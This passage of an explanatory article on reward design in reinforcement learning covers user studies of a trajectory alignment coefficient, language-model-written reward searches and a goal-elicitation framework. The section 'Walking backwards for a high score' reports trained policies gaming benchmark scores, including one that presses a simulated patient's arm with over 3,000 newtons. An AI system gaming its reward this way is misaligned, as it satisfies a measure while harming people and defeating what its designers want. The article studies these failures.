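The coefficient also weights all disagreements equally. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, so a reward that misorders one pair scores 0.97. If that pair is the best and second-best behaviours, training may produce the second-best every time, while the same error lower in the ranking might do no harm.

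Its practical advantage is that a designer can see the score as soon as they change a number, without training an agent for hours. Potential-based shaping also doesn't affect the score, provided that the trajectories start in the same state and continue indefinitely.

### Picking the better of two rewards

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners who had all done reinforcement learning research. They saw a ranking of 12 trajectories from Hungry-Thirsty, with video clips, and then repeatedly chose between two reward functions. Many of the reward functions came from participants in Booth and colleagues' study, and the researchers deliberately included some that scored states. A choice was correct if agents trained with that reward function avoided hunger better, averaged over three learning algorithms and many settings.

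| What participants saw | Correct choices | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| The two rewards | 65% | 661 seconds |
| The rewards and their coefficients | 93% | 334 seconds |
| The rewards, their coefficients and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 393 seconds |

Without the score, 55% of participants did no better than chance, although three made no mistakes. Six took longer without the score than with it, yet still made worse choices.

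Participants had the ranking and the clips in every condition, so in principle they could have calculated the returns themselves. One participant said so, and added that doing this on paper for all the trajectories would be hard and slow. This supports the idea that people who score states often know how rewards add up but skip the sum, which they don't have to do when they are given the coefficient.

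The test was easier for the coefficient because the ranking came from the task's own measure of success and so contained no errors. The times also leave out the work of making a ranking, which someone would have to do in a real project. The test also involved choosing between two finished rewards, which is easier than writing one.

### Eight weights for a lunar lander

The follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), had practitioners set the reward weights themselves. The task was Lunar Lander, in which an agent has to land a spacecraft between two flags. The reward is a weighted sum of eight features, and suitable weights differ so much in size that giving every feature the same weight doesn't work. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better landing in 148 pairs of clips. Participants saw 15 of those pairs.

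Eleven practitioners took part, and the researchers randomly assigned six to see the coefficient after each change. The other five saw only each trajectory's return, which was enough to check the pairs one at a time. The study therefore measured what a single summary number adds to information people already have.

Agents trained with the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when people had the score and 20% when they didn't. People with the score also reported about 30% less workload. They still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

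The difference of 43 points is large but very uncertain, with standard errors of 18 and 20 points. With five people, an average of 20% and a standard error of 20 points are possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person in that group had succeeded, its average would have doubled to 40%. The researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only whether the score helped. Their p-value of 0.042 would roughly double in a two-sided test and exceed the usual threshold of 0.05.

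The two studies found effects in the same direction, and the first had a clearer result because it compared each person with themselves. Based on both studies, the coefficient probably helps practitioners who have a good ranking, but there is little evidence about what happens when the ranking is poor.

### When the ranking is wrong

Suppose a person gets 10% of comparisons wrong. A perfect reward would agree with 90% of the person's choices and have a coefficient of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while a reward with a coefficient of 1 would reproduce the person's errors. Over 15 comparisons, the person has only a 21% chance of making no errors. A designer who keeps adjusting the weights until the coefficient reaches 1 may therefore make the reward worse.

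Random errors matter less when there are many comparisons. In the second half of the 2026 paper, the researchers had software adjust the weights to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient, so people only had to compare clips. They proved that, under certain assumptions, errors in the comparisons don't change which reward comes out best, as long as the person is more likely to be right than wrong about each pair. In Lunar Lander and two other standard tasks, the learned rewards did at least as well as rewards learned with the usual method.

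Collecting more comparisons won't help if people make systematic mistakes, such as consistently preferring a smooth landing beside the pad to a bumpy one on it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* warns that a ranking that doesn't reflect a person's actual beliefs could mislead the whole design process.

### Letting a language model write the reward

Comparing clips is one way to avoid writing numbers. Another is to describe the task in words and have a language model write the reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, compares methods that do this. Nearly all of them automate the trial and error that human designers already use:

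1. The model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions.
2. Software checks that the code runs and trains an agent with each reward.
3. A benchmark score, or another model that looks at images of the agent, rates the results.
4. The model revises the best reward, and the process starts again.

In one run, the model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. The agents trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. The software kept the best reward and showed the model how that reward's parts, such as the points for reaching the button, had changed during training. Most of the searches in the comparison trained 40 agents each, while the practitioners in Hungry-Thirsty tried only about four rewards, so a large part of the advantage may come from testing more rewards.

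The researchers built a benchmark called BIRD, which runs different methods under the same conditions, and used it to test 30 design choices separately. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the agent that earned the most reward during training, instead of the last one
- summarising the feedback for the model
- judging rewards by whether the agent completed the task
- showing the model the last four turns of its work

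Giving the model tips on how to write rewards was one of 26 choices that had no clear benefit. Many of the other 25 were the researchers' own ideas, which suggests that intuition is also a poor guide to improving these systems. A simple combination of choices, found by trying 24 versions, beat all six published methods it was compared with.

Like end-user programmers, models mostly adjusted the weights in a reward after the first round and seldom changed its structure. Further rounds may therefore not add what the first version left out.

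### Walking backwards for a high score

A high benchmark score doesn't always mean that the robot does what people want. Two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 clips and rated how completely the robot had done the task and how natural its behaviour looked. For a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl, 9 of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available benchmark reward, but the raters found all nine unnatural. To check that the benchmark was at fault, the researchers programmed robots to hop while facing backwards or to rock in place, and these robots scored about as well.

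In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well, but at one point it made the robot press on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

These were the worst cases. Of 75 clips that the raters considered largely successful, 11 (15%) looked very unnatural. The two raters were not independent, since both had worked on the study. They also agreed less about naturalness than about success, but it doesn't take a large panel to judge that the patient's arm matters.

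The fault in the walking score came from the benchmark, not the language model. The score multiplies measures of posture, speed and low effort, so a robot has to satisfy all three. This avoids the mistake of adding up points for "clean and quiet", but the formula doesn't cover which way the robot faces or how it moves its legs. When a search uses such a score to choose between rewards, a better search will more reliably find rewards that exploit these omissions.

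Using a model as the judge doesn't solve this either. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings of the highest-scoring policies differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, while human ratings differed by about 0.23. The model also rated clips that had inaccurate task descriptions or camera angles that hid the part of the scene that mattered. The researchers discovered these problems only when people watched the clips.

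### Asking what each objective is for

If the mistakes are in the description of the task, it makes sense to help people write a better one. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a procedure for non-experts. The designer lists everything they want in ordinary language and keeps asking why each item matters until the answers are goals worth having for their own sake. They then choose something measurable for each goal.

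| First objectives | Why they matter | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic, avoid construction | Less time | Trip duration |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Less cost | Trip cost |

Asking why addresses the habit of specifying steps instead of outcomes. For example, a car rewarded for the step "avoid traffic" might take a long detour on empty roads. Asking why the car should avoid traffic leads the designer to trip duration, which the detour would increase.

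Choosing the measurement can bring the problem back. Shi and Knox suggest measuring peak acceleration or jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) for the goal of minimising collisions. A crash produces both, but so does braking hard to avoid one.

The second step removes redundant measurements. The designer draws a diagram of which quantities cause which others, and an algorithm picks the set that covers every quantity and takes the least effort to measure. A quantity counts as covered if it is in the set or if all of its direct causes are covered. The method works only if the diagram is complete. Someone who thinks trip duration depends only on speed could replace duration with speed, and the car might then drive fast in the wrong direction.

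In the third step, the designer answers questions about imaginary trips, and the answers determine the weights. Suppose the reward subtracts 1 point for each minute and *w* points for each pound spent, where *w* is between 0 and 8. The software asks whether the designer would pay £1 to save four minutes. If they say yes, *w* is below 4, and the next question is about two minutes. Each answer halves the range, so after five answers it is 0.25 wide. With more weights the geometry is harder, but the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of weights.

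People who answer such questions judge whole trips and never have to score a single state, so the method avoids the most common fault in Hungry-Thirsty. But it handles wrong answers poorly. If the true *w* is 5 and the designer mistakenly says yes to the first question, the software permanently rules out everything above 4. Even if the designer answers every later question correctly, the estimate can end up between 3.75 and 4. A contradiction between answers is often the only sign of a mistake, and this method never produces one, which Shi and Knox count as an advantage.

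The framework is theoretical, and Shi and Knox did not test it with users. Repeating the household-robot study with "why" questions could show whether they reduce the share of faulty programs that state steps.

### Do the mistakes disappear or move?

Some aids can largely eliminate mistakes in arithmetic. Someone who ranks whole trajectories doesn't need to work out how rewards add up. A search that trains 40 agents will discard a reward that keeps them at the water, provided that the score used to choose between rewards is right. BIRD measured the trained agents' performance but didn't classify the faults in the model's rewards, so we can't tell whether models score states less often than people do.

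Aids are more likely to reduce omissions. For example, suppose the cleaning robot's owner still gives it one point for each piece of dirt it picks up, and checks this reward by ranking some clips.

| What the robot does | Return | Owner's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans once, then waits | 4 | 1st |
| Picks up two pieces, then waits | 2 | 2nd |
| Waits the whole time | 0 | 3rd |
| Cleans, tips out the dirt, repeats | 40 | 4th |

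If the owner ranks only the first three clips, the coefficient is 1. Adding the fourth clip lowers it to 0, because the reward gives that clip the highest score. The aid reveals the mistake only if somebody includes the behaviour the owner forgot. Describing the task to a language model has the same weakness. A capable model might account for the bin without being told, but if the benchmark score also counts pieces of dirt, the search will choose the robot that tips dirt out of the bin. A robot that used inverse reward design might at least act cautiously in situations its designer had never considered.

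One way to get the missing clip is to train an agent with the proposed reward and record what it does. The designer then adds the recording to the set and ranks the clips again. They only have to recognise bad behaviour, which people do fairly well, instead of imagining it in advance. This takes longer than checking the coefficient alone, but the designer needs to do it only when the score looks good.

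But recordings don't show everything. People who watched the scratching robot often couldn't tell whether its tool was touching the patient, let alone how hard it was pressing. To catch a fault in how hard the tool presses, a designer would first have to realise that force matters, then display it next to the video.
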